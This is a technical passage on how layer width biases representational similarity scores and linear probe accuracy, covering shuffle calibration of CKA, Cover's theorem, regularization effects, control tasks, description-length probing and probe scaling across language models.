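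The only formal test of the objection used the Pythia models. The prediction, fixed in advance, was that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10, but the trend fell by only 0.03. The best raw score rose by about 0.024 with each doubling of model size, while the threshold rose by only 0.006, so the condition for a reversal was not met. Whether calibrating a maximum erases a trend depends on the model family.

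### Comparing fixed layers

Choosing the layers in advance avoids the search. Shi and colleagues compared models at mid depth and at the last layer, and calibrated CKA increased with model size at both depths in all four families. They conclude that it remains open whether models converge in their overall arrangement of inputs.

In LLaMA-1, the larger models were more similar to vision models at both of these depths, but not at the depth where they matched best. A larger model can match better at the last layer simply because its best-matching layers are closer to the end, even if its best match is no stronger.

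The evidence from fixed layers also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each have three sizes, and three scores in random order would increase with size one time in six, so no result can be statistically significant. Depth and width also increase with size in both families. The trend depends on preprocessing too. When Shi and colleagues did not clip large activations, CKA at mid depth in BLOOMZ fell with size for all 17 vision models.

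The replication did not reproduce the full drop that Gröger and colleagues reported. Over 187 pairs of models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's rank from 0.50 to 0.40, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed at 0.51. The difference between these two changes could not be distinguished from zero. The original study used a different set of models, which included a larger LLaMA model.

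The results for debiased CKA are harder to reconcile. Calibration hardly changed its correlation in the replication, from 0.37 to 0.36, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in the original. Calibration should barely change a score whose chance level is already zero for every layer pair. Shi and colleagues used the same estimator and could not explain the discrepancy, so the original −0.01 should carry little weight for now.

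A researcher who needs the best-matching layers can choose them with debiased CKA on half of the inputs and compute the score on the other half. Chance fluctuations in the second half then cannot affect which layers are chosen, and the chance level is that of the chosen layers.

### What shuffling leaves uncorrected

Calibration sets a metric's zero point but does not make the metric respond equally to equal amounts of shared signal. For the two layers that share 500 directions, raw CKA on 1,024 inputs is about 0.76 at a width of 1,024 and 0.96 at a width of 4,096. Calibration lowers these scores to 0.51 and 0.88, the values that unlimited inputs would give, but the wider pair still scores much higher.

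Calibration also keeps any similarity that comes from the inputs, such as the CKA of 0.96 between two untrained layers of 1,024 units in the earlier example. Shuffling breaks the pairing of inputs between the layers, so this similarity counts as signal. Gröger and colleagues report calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks with shared inputs, but such scores require inputs whose effective dimension is far above the width of the layers, according to the earlier formula.

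The choice of significance level matters more when the sample is small. Gröger and colleagues repeated the vision–language comparison at levels of 1%, 5% and 10% and reached the same conclusions, as expected with 1,024 inputs, because the thresholds are nearly identical at that sample size. With 20 inputs, the threshold for debiased CKA is roughly 0.13 at the 5% level and 0.18 at the 1% level, so a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.20 or 0.15, respectively.

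Using the average of the shuffled scores instead of the threshold avoids this choice. Gröger and colleagues found that this also brings the scores of unrelated layers to zero. Keeping the negative values lets chance fluctuations cancel when one averages over many pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues advise against dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, which distorted the results when those scores were skewed.

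Dependent inputs can cause much larger errors because they violate exchangeability. Suppose the sample consists of 32 texts with 32 tokens each, and each layer gives all tokens of a text the same activations. The layers are otherwise unrelated, and each has an effective dimension of 1,024 across texts. There are 1,024 rows but only 32 distinct inputs, so raw CKA is about 0.97 by chance. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up the texts and gives a threshold of about 0.03. The calibrated score therefore stays at about 0.97, although the layers share only the grouping of tokens into texts.

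Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Shuffling whole texts keeps the tokens of each text together, so the shuffled scores in this example are also about 0.97 and the calibrated score is near zero. Shuffling tokens only within their own text tests whether the layers share any structure beyond which text each token comes from. Similarly, one can shuffle images only within known categories. The shuffled scores then still include the similarity due to categories, so a calibrated score above zero is evidence that the two models also represent individual images similarly.

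## What a linear probe gains from a wider layer

Probe accuracy measures how well labels can be predicted from a single layer, whereas similarity scores compare two layers. A wider layer gives the probe more weights, so it can fit the training inputs more easily without necessarily being more accurate on new ones. Learning the extra weights takes more labeled examples or stronger regularization. A wider layer also gives the probe more functions of the input to combine, which can raise accuracy even if the network is untrained.

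### The probe and its weights

A linear probe gives each class c the score

w_c · x + b_c

where x holds the layer's activations for one input, w_c has one weight per unit and b_c is a constant called the bias. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. With C classes it has C × (p + 1) parameters, although two classes require only one score, whose sign decides the class.

| Width | 2 classes | 17 parts of speech | 1,000 ImageNet classes |
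|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 385 | 6,545 | 385,000 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 17,425 | 1,025,000 |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 69,649 | 4,097,000 |
| 7,168 | 7,169 | 121,873 | 7,169,000 |

A linear probe may have more parameters than its task needs. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports on a transformer with 512 units that models a board game. A linear probe with 98,304 weights reads the state of all 64 squares with 99% accuracy. A probe that builds its weights from shared vectors for squares and states is nearly perfect with 56,582 parameters.

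### Which labelings a probe can fit

There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n points into two classes. In 1965, Thomas Cover proved how many of them a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point in either class, so one labeling becomes two. Otherwise the new point's class is already settled. For a probe with a bias term and p units, the count comes to

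2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p)]

The points must be in general position, which here means that no p + 1 of them lie in a common hyperplane.

When n ≤ p + 1, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient for n − 1 and adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the probe can fit all 2ⁿ labelings. The case n = p + 1 also has a direct proof. We append a 1 to each input's activations for the bias and stack the results as rows of a square matrix X, which is invertible because the inputs are in general position. For any list y of labels +1 and −1, the weights X⁻¹y then give each input a score equal to its label.

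Beyond that point, the share of labelings the probe can fit falls from almost all to almost none over a narrow range centered on 2(p + 1) inputs. At a width of 768, the midpoint is 1,538 inputs, and the probe can fit 99.99% of labelings of 1,400 inputs but only 0.004% of labelings of 1,700. With 5,000 inputs, perfect training accuracy is therefore strong evidence of structure at a width of 1,024 but no evidence at 4,096, where a probe could almost always fit random labels. A probe trained on random labels would be right half the time on new inputs.

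For a linear probe, as for canonical correlation, the relevant width is the number of linearly independent columns. A probe on the 4,096-unit layer described earlier, which has an effective dimension of 40, can still fit any labeling of 4,097 inputs, although it may need very large weights on the low-variance directions.

*RankMe* (2022) uses Cover's theorem to argue that higher-rank representations allow higher training accuracy. To extend this to test accuracy, it has to assume that linear probes do not overfit, which is often false when labels are scarce.

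The theorem does have a consequence for new inputs if a layer maps all inputs of one kind to a single point, because a probe that classifies one of them correctly then classifies them all correctly. Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) prove in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* that, for such layers, a linear probe can solve every possible task on K kinds of input only if the activations span at least K − 1 dimensions. A 768-unit layer is therefore too narrow to support every division of 1,000 kinds of image into two classes. But few applications need every division, and a linear probe can tell the 1,000 kinds apart in two dimensions if each kind has its own point on a circle.

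### What the extra weights cost

The earlier example uses two equal Gaussian clusters with noise of variance 1 on every unit. If their centers are 4 apart in a layer of 1,024 units and 5 apart in a layer of 4,096, a probe with ideal weights is right 98% of the time in the narrow layer and 99% in the wide one, so the wide layer separates the classes better.

Now fit the probe by least squares to n labels of +1 and −1, with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A very strong penalty makes the weights point from one class's average to the other's. Sampling error in the two averages adds about 4p/n to the squared length of that line, on top of the true squared distance Δ². The accuracy on new inputs is then about

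Φ( (Δ/2) / √(1 + 4p/(nΔ²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Without a penalty, the probe must also estimate how the units vary together. For p < n, this multiplies the number inside Φ by √(1 − p/n).

| Labels | Penalty | Accuracy at width 1,024 | Accuracy at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Strong | 85% | 82% |
| 5,000 | None | 96% | 84% |
| 5,000 | Strong | 97% | 99% |
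| 100,000 | None | 98% | 99% |

With 5,000 labels for each layer, the penalty alone determines which layer looks better. With 100 labels, the wide layer looks worse even under a strong penalty, which is the best choice when the noise is equal in every direction. Both formulas depend on width p and sample size n only through the ratio p/n, so a layer with four times as many units and the same separation needs four times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

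Real encoders show the same reversal. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, trained linear probes on 169 image encoders with different numbers of ImageNet labels. For two of the encoders, they compared a wider and a narrower representation from the same network:

| Encoder | Width | All labels | 1% of labels | 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
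| MUGS, ViT-S/16 | 1,536 | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| MUGS, ViT-S/16 | 384 | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 1,280 | 84.4% | 75.8% | 63.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 1,024 | 84.3% | 76.5% | 65.5% |

The 1,536 units of the MUGS encoder appear to be the outputs of its last four blocks, 384 from each. If so, the wide probe could have matched the narrow one by setting three quarters of its weights to zero. Instead, it scored 8.3 points lower with three labels per class. Dubois and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each representation, so a badly chosen penalty is unlikely to be the cause. A single penalty on all weights cannot set to zero only the weights for blocks the probe does not need.

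They also split each probe's error into parts, including usability error, which comes from the probe's mistakes on its own training images, and probe generalization error, which is the additional error on images it has not seen. In comparisons that varied only the width, each unit increase in log width lowered usability error by 3.9 points and raised probe generalization error by 3.8. These changes nearly cancel, which is consistent with the tiny differences in the table when all labels are available. Part of the fall in usability error may occur simply because a larger probe fits its training set better.

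With plentiful labels, extra width seldom reduces a linear probe's accuracy. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) reports accuracies of 76.1%, 76.6%, 77.0% and 77.0% for a small vision transformer with representations of 384, 768, 1,536 and 2,304 units, respectively. Each wider representation adds the outputs of earlier blocks, so the gain may come from the information in those outputs as well as from the probe's additional weights.

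### More units as more random features

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of units, so it can't predict some properties well. Suppose an input belongs to the positive class when two independent units, each symmetric around zero, have the same sign. No weighted sum of those two units predicts the class well. But if a random layer computes many weighted sums of them and sets negative results to zero, a probe on that layer can approximate the rule well. Adding units to the random layer gives the probe a greater variety of nonlinear functions to combine, even though the layer has not been trained.

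Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, measured how well such features work for sentence classification. Their simplest encoder multiplies each word's pretrained 300-unit vector by a random matrix, then pools the results over the sentence by taking each unit's average or maximum. They trained only the logistic regression on top. In a separate test, they replaced the pretrained word vectors with random ones.

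| Encoder | Width | Type of question | Movie reviews | Subjectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled random word vectors | 300 | 72.4% | 62.9% | 80.5% |
| Pooled random word vectors | 4,096 | 85.0% | 71.8% | 88.5% |
| Pooled pretrained word vectors | 300 | 81.5% | 77.3% | 91.3% |
| Random projection of pretrained vectors | 4,096 | 88.8% | 77.4% | 91.9% |
| InferSent, a trained encoder | 4,096 | 90.8% | 79.7% | 92.6% |

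The random word vectors show the effect of width most clearly, because neither the vectors nor the encoder is learned. In 4,096 dimensions, the vectors of different words interfere less with each other, so the probe can assign separate weights to more words.

The gain from projecting pretrained vectors is harder to interpret. With average pooling, the projection is linear, so every weighted sum of its 4,096 outputs is also a weighted sum of the original 300 units, and any improvement must come from how the larger probe trains. Maximum pooling creates features that are not weighted sums of the original units. Wieting and Kiela chose between the two pooling methods for each task on validation data, so the gains in their scores could come from the new features, the training of the larger probe, or both.

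The projection raised accuracy from 87.5% to 97.1% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, but the extra width did not restore information that the encoder had discarded. Accuracy at detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped stayed at chance (50.0% and 49.8%), since pooling ignores word order.

Most scores kept rising as the width increased to 24,576 units, although a few tasks showed signs of overfitting. A random recurrent network of that width classified 92.2% of questions correctly, more than the trained encoder InferSent. But projecting trained embeddings to the same width often lowered their scores. For example, the accuracy of SkipThought, another trained encoder, fell from 79.4% to 75.2% on movie reviews. An upward linear projection loses no information, so the scores probably fell because the default training settings suited the larger probe less well.

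At about 4,096 units, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points over ten tasks, while SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower than the random encoder. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same width. If the trained encoders had been compared with 300-unit word averages instead, much of the apparent benefit of training would have come from width.

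### Comparing embeddings of different size

In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) make the same criticism of published comparisons, whose embeddings ranged from 300 to about 24,000 units. They trained word2vec vectors of increasing size, averaged them over each sentence and ran logistic regression on six tasks. The average score rose with size, quickly at first and then more slowly. Two dedicated sentence encoders, USE (512 units) and Sent2Vec (700 units), had little or no advantage over averaged word vectors of the same size.

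Eger and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare embeddings of the same or similar size. This makes sense for testing whether a training method produces better features. But for someone choosing an embedding to use, a wide one that scores higher is better, whatever the reason, if they have room to store it. The experiment also doesn't isolate the probe's contribution, because wider word vectors may have captured more information during training.

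They also recommend testing more than one type of classifier, since a linear probe favors large embeddings. A small neural network can build its own nonlinear features, so it might depend less on the embedding already containing them.

Evaluations still have no settled way to account for width. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) reports that common widths range from a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions and that the effect of width on accuracy remains unclear. It cites findings that randomly removing up to half the dimensions reduces performance by less than 10%, while removing more than about 90% makes accuracy drop quickly. These findings suggest that a twofold difference in width matters less than a tenfold one. But the disputed differences between models are often small, and a loss of a few percent is enough to reverse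 them.

### Penalties depend on scale

The same penalty setting can have different effects in two layers. If every activation is ten times as large, the probe can use weights a tenth the size, and the penalty is effectively a hundred times weaker. Scaling every activation vector to unit length removes this difference but makes the penalty's effect depend on width. A layer of p independent units then has a variance of about 1/p per unit, so the same penalty acts four times as strongly on each unit at a width of 4,096 as at 1,024.

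For a least-squares probe with penalty α, the number of weights that the data effectively determine is

λ₁/(λ₁ + α) + … + λ_p/(λ_p + α)

where the λᵢ are the covariance eigenvalues. With the total variance scaled to 1 and α = 0.005, this number is 167 for 1,024 independent units of equal variance and 191 for 4,096. For the 4,096-unit layer with an effective dimension of 40, it is 107. The penalized probe on that layer is less flexible than the one on the narrow layer, even though it has four times as many parameters.

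*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) compared representations of different sizes by giving the probe two copies of the smaller one. Accuracy improved, although the copies added no information. The paper suggests that a change in the optimization may be the reason. With two copies, each gradient step changes the probe's output twice as much. If the probe's weights are penalized, splitting a weight equally between the copies also halves its penalty. Padding a narrow layer with copies therefore matches the number of parameters but not the training conditions.

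Normalization can also change how encoders rank. When Eger and colleagues standardized each unit and then scaled each embedding to unit length, the order of USE, Sent2Vec and 800-unit word2vec changed in tests that trained a model on top of the embeddings. The effect was larger when they trained no model and instead correlated the embeddings' cosine similarity with human judgments of sentence similarity. The correlation for averaged GloVe vectors rose from 0.41 to 0.62, while USE stayed at 0.70, and the range across nine encoders shrank from 29 points to 9. They recommend deciding for each encoder and task whether to normalize.

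Published protocols differ in how much they adapt the probe's training to each model. *VICReg* (2021) trained the probe on its ResNet-50 with a fixed learning rate of 0.02 and a fixed penalty. Reusing such settings is reasonable for models of one architecture, but at another width they may happen to suit one layer better than another. *No Reason for No Supervision* (2022) scaled features to unit length and chose the learning rate and penalty for each model on a held-out fifth of the training data, which is much safer when comparing models of different widths.

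### How many labels a comparison needs

In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how much data it takes to tell two probes apart. In one test, they predicted the tense of a sentence from BERT, a language model with 768 units, and from averaged GloVe vectors with 300 dimensions. They required an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two accuracies, which was about three points in most of their samples. A test set of 1,024 sentences was too small, but 4,096 were enough with a training set of 16,384.

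They also propose a way to plan the size of a dataset from a small pilot study. It uses a general bound from learning theory, which gives the number of training labels as

n = 2 × ln(2F/δ) / ε²

where F is the number of different probes that the computer can represent, δ is the accepted probability of failure and ε is half the accuracy gap in the pilot. For a width of 4,096, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁸, they arrive at about 40,000 labels.

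That figure rests on a mistake in counting the probes. Each of a probe's p + 1 weights is a 32-bit number that can take 2³² values independently of the others, so the number of probes is 2³² raised to the power p + 1. Zhu and colleagues instead multiply 2³² by p + 1. Under their count, the number of labels required rises by only about 6% when the layer widens from 300 to 4,096 units, whereas the correct count makes it rise almost in proportion to width, from 5.4 million to 73 million.

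The corrected numbers are too high to be useful, since 16,384 training sentences were enough in practice. The bound covers the worst case and ignores both the penalty and any structure in the activations. The original recommendations for BERT and GloVe also ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the pilot sample, because a small error in the measured gap has a large effect on 1/ε².

Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations with a more practical method, which draws many test sets of a given size from the available data and counts how often the difference between the probes is significant. This shows whether a difference is reliable, but not what causes it. BERT has more than twice as many units as GloVe, so some of its lead could be due to width. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of training labels would show how much the ranking depends on that number. Repeating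 it with an untrained network of each width would show how much accuracy random features provide.

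## Controls for probe capacity

A wider layer can raise a probe's accuracy even if the network has learned nothing more about the property being probed. Several controls are meant to separate the probe's contribution to accuracy from the layer's. Researchers have mostly tested them on layers of equal width, and none fully removes the effect of width.

### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that the network cannot have learned. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and applied it to every occurrence of that word. If "bank" is assigned the adverb tag, it is labeled an adverb throughout the training and test data.

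The probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Because most words in the test data also occur in the training data, memorization carries over, and test accuracy shows how much the probe has memorized. Hewitt and Liang then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two contextual layers of 1,024 units each. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences, using a set of 45 tags.

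| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank at most 10 | First | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | Second | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

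On the first layer, the largest probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer, using fewer training sentences and penalizing large weights all helped on this task, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not.

The first ELMo layer gives slightly higher accuracy than the second, but the second is clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it to guess the part of speech. Since both layers have 1,024 units, width cannot explain the difference. The pattern is less clear when probes predict which word each word depends on grammatically. On that task, the first layer is slightly more selective with a bilinear probe (6.7 against 6.2), but the second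 is more selective with a nonlinear one (1.4 against −1.0).

Accuracy on the real tags hardly varies in the table, so selectivity mostly ranks probes and layers by how badly they do on the random tags. A layer that discards word identity will score as more selective even if it encodes parts of speech no better.

### Why a wider layer looks less selective

A simple model shows how strongly width can affect the control task. Suppose a text contains 10,000 equally common word types, each with a random label from two classes. A layer represents every occurrence of a word by the same vector of p independent Gaussian units. A least-squares probe without a penalty then labels new occurrences correctly with probability

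Φ( √(r / (1 − r)) ), where r = p / 10,000

and Φ is the same function as in the earlier accuracy formula. The probability is 63% at a width of 1,024 and 80% at 4,096. From 9,999 units on, the probe can memorize every label, as Cover's theorem implies.

If accuracy on the real task is 97% at both widths, selectivity falls from 34 to 17 points, even though the wider layer encodes the real property just as well. Low selectivity in a wide layer can therefore result from width alone.

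Limiting the probe's rank does not equalize capacity across widths. At width p, a linear probe of rank 10 for 45 tags has 10 × (p + 45) weights, which is 10,690 at a width of 1,024 and 41,410 at 4,096. A probe that separates two classes with a single score already has rank 1, so its rank cannot be lowered.

A more informative approach would be to tune the penalty separately for each layer until both layers reach the same accuracy on the control task, then compare their accuracy on the real task. The control task requires a unit that recurs in the data, such as a word. If every input is a different sentence, memorizing random labels won't help on the test set unless the labels are assigned to something the sentences share, such as the person they mention.

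### Shuffling labels one example at a time

A more common check is to give each example its own random label. The probe may fit these labels perfectly on the training inputs, and by Cover's theorem a wider layer makes this easier. But the test labels are independent of the training data, so expected test accuracy is at chance whatever the probe's size or the layer's width.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of nine models that answer questions about images. The probes detected whether the model had received the real image or a black one, with 1,000 inputs of each kind. At the best layer of every model, accuracy on held-out inputs was at least 99%. As a control, Hong and Quan also trained probes on random labels. They conclude that the original probes' accuracy reflects a signal specific to the missing image rather than a general ability to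 separate arbitrary groups.

The conclusion is right, but the high accuracy on held-out inputs already establishes it. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on 1,600 inputs. A probe on a layer of 4,096 units can separate those inputs into almost any two groups, and chance accuracy on held-out random labels does not show that it can't.

Shuffled labels help find mistakes in the evaluation. Accuracy on them rises above chance if some test inputs are also in the training set with the same labels, or if one picks the best of many layers by test accuracy. With 400 test inputs and 40 layers, the best layer could average up to about 55% on two equally common random labels, or less if the layers resemble each other. Measuring capacity with shuffled labels requires looking at accuracy on the training set.

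### Control accuracy depends on the layer too

The control task is meant to measure the probe, but its result also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the layer. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) demonstrated this with GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that learns a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the tag, without a separate classifier. They ran all three on the trained model and on a copy with random parameters.

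| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

On the trained model, the learned prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three methods (20 points, against 41 for the linear probe), which would suggest that it learns the most by itself. On the untrained model, it is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. If that were true, this accuracy would be the same on both models, but it was lower on the untrained model for every method.

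The linear probe's control accuracy fell by 13 points with no change in width. In the simple model above, quadrupling the width raised control accuracy by 17 points. So a difference in control accuracy between a narrow layer and a wide one could come from the number of weights, how clearly the layers encode word identity, or both. Matching two layers on control accuracy has the same weakness. A wide layer that encodes word identity less clearly would get a weaker penalty than one that encodes it more clearly, and so a more flexible probe on the real task.

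### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also counts how hard it was for the probe to reach that accuracy. In the paper's setup, Alice has a layer's activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe.

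In the online version of this code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both train the same probe on everything sent so far. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. The probe trained on those labels, θ₁, then encodes the next block, up to label t₂, and so on. If p_θ(y | x) is the probability that probe θ gives to the correct label y, the total length for S blocks is

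t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(y | x)

The sum runs over all later labels, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, because its predictions are already good in the early blocks. The code length is closely related to the area under a learning curve.

For a small example, take the earlier pair of Gaussian clusters with centers 4 apart. Using the earlier accuracy formula for a strongly penalized probe, and assuming its probabilities are well calibrated, Alice needs about this many bits for 1,600 labels:

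| Labels | Bits per label, width 1,024 | Bits for the block | Bits per label, width 4,096 | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.48 | 48 | 0.78 | 78 |
| 201–400 | 0.32 | 65 | 0.64 | 128 |
| 401–800 | 0.21 | 86 | 0.48 | 190 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.15 | 121 | 0.32 | 258 |
| Total | | 420 | | 754 |

Description length therefore does not remove the dependence on width. The clusters are equally separable in both layers, but the wider one needs almost 80% more bits because its probe has more weights to learn. With far more labels, the code length for both layers approaches about 0.09 bits per label, so the gap depends on dataset size. The longer code is a fair measure of how easily a probe can learn the property, but it doesn't mean that the wider layer encodes the property less clearly.

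Voita and Titov tested the measure on ELMo with real and random part-of-speech tags. They included layer 0, the word embeddings that feed the two contextual layers. With a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the online code gave these results:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
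| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, presumably because real tags depend on context and the embeddings contain none. But the code for the random tags is much longer, and this was true for all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten. Ranking layers 1 and 2 by code length also gave the same order with every random seed, but ranking them by accuracy did not.

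The two controls give different rankings of ELMo's layers for parts of speech. The code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1, but selectivity is higher at layer 2. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random tags also puts layer 2 ahead, with 602 kilobits to layer 1's 419. The ranking therefore depends on whether one penalizes a layer for making words easy to identify.

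A second version of the code includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and prunes units that add more to the length than they save. At layer 1, the probe for the real tags kept 664 of the 1,024 inputs and fewer than 60 units in each hidden layer, while the probe for the random tags kept 824 inputs and about 260 to 270 units per hidden layer. Pruning might make this version less sensitive to width when many of a layer's units are irrelevant, but all the ELMo layers have 1,024 units, so the experiments don't test this.

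### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network of the same architecture gives the probe the same number of weights and a comparable supply of random features. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly on this network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. A nonlinear probe tagged 97.1% and 97.0% correctly. Accuracy on random tags was much higher on the untrained network (75.7% against 65.2% with the linear probe), so its probe probably relied more on word identity.

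Code length shows a clearer gap between trained and random layers than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, Voita and Titov compared ELMo's first layer with a version that had random weights above the embeddings. Accuracy was 97.8% for the trained layer and 95.7% for the random one, while the online code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. However, for deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the code that includes the probe's weights was slightly shorter with a random second layer (54.3 kilobits) than with the trained one (56.8), although the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

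The result depends heavily on which parameters are random. Both ELMo baselines kept the trained word embeddings, which alone allow more than 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues randomized all of GPT-2's parameters, and the linear probe's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. They also trained every probe for only one pass through the data, which may not be enough to learn from random embeddings. If the baseline keeps the trained embeddings, the measured gain from training reflects only what the later layers learned, whereas after a full reset it also includes what the embeddings learned.

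Even when each model has its own baseline, the result can depend on how the gains are compared across widths. Suppose a probe on a 1,024-unit layer is right 70% of the time before the model is trained and 90% after, and a probe on a 4,096-unit layer is right 80% of the time before and 93% after. Training raised accuracy by 20 points on the narrow layer and only 13 on the wide one, but it removed similar shares of the errors, 67% and 65%. Reporting all four accuracies is safest.

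Probes on layers of equal width can also differ in capacity. A trained layer can have a much lower effective dimension than an untrained one, which leaves a penalized probe with fewer usable weights on the trained layer. Comparing the two networks at several penalty strengths shows whether the gain from training depends on the penalty.

### Accuracy at several probe sizes

One can also plot accuracy against the size of the probe instead of choosing a single size. Voita and Titov's results for probes with one hidden layer give such curves for ELMo:

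| Hidden units | Layer 1, real tags | Layer 1, random tags | Layer 2, real tags | Layer 2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.6% | 82.0% | 97.2% | 75.0% |
| 100 | 97.6% | 86.4% | 97.1% | 80.0% |
| 250 | 97.5% | 89.9% | 97.1% | 84.2% |
| 500 | 97.5% | 91.6% | 97.0% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |

The curves for the real tags are flat, so 50 hidden units are enough. Layer 1 scores highest at every probe size. The curves for the random tags keep rising because each added unit lets the probe memorize more words.

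When layers differ in width, probes can be matched in size by number of hidden units or by number of weights. For 45 tags, a probe with 50 hidden units has about 207,000 weights on a 4,096-unit layer, while a probe on a 1,024-unit layer needs 194 hidden units to have as many. If the wide layer scores higher under both kinds of matching, probe size is unlikely to explain the difference. If the layers rank differently under the two, the experiment does not show which layer is better. The experiment should also vary the number of training labels.

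### Safety probes on 20 language models

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is the largest study of how probes change with model size. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 32 to a million labels. In one of their six tasks, the probe classifies statements as true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", so surface wording provides little information about which one is true.

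The study used two linear probes. The smaller one reads a single layer at the last token, so its number of weights equals the layer's width. The larger one reads every layer at every token. Error is the probability that a probe ranks a random true–false pair in the wrong order, which equals 1 minus the area under the ROC curve. Chance error is 0.5.

With a million labels, the error of the larger probe on the truth task was close to a power law in the number of parameters. For the Qwen2.5 family, with N in billions of parameters,

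error ≈ 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 0.86. It fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. Larger models also needed fewer labels to get halfway from chance to their lowest error:

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Layers | Weights, larger probe | Labels to halfway, larger probe | Labels to halfway, smaller probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 21,504 | 8,177 | 1,788 |
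| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 43,008 | 2,036 | 395 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 73,728 | 975 | 127 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 100,352 | 2,132 | 99 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 245,760 | 846 | 65 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 327,680 | 1,356 | 63 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 655,360 | 243 | 15 |

For the larger probe, the number of labels needed falls from about 8,200 to 240 as model size increases, except that the 7B and 32B models each needed more labels than the next smaller model.

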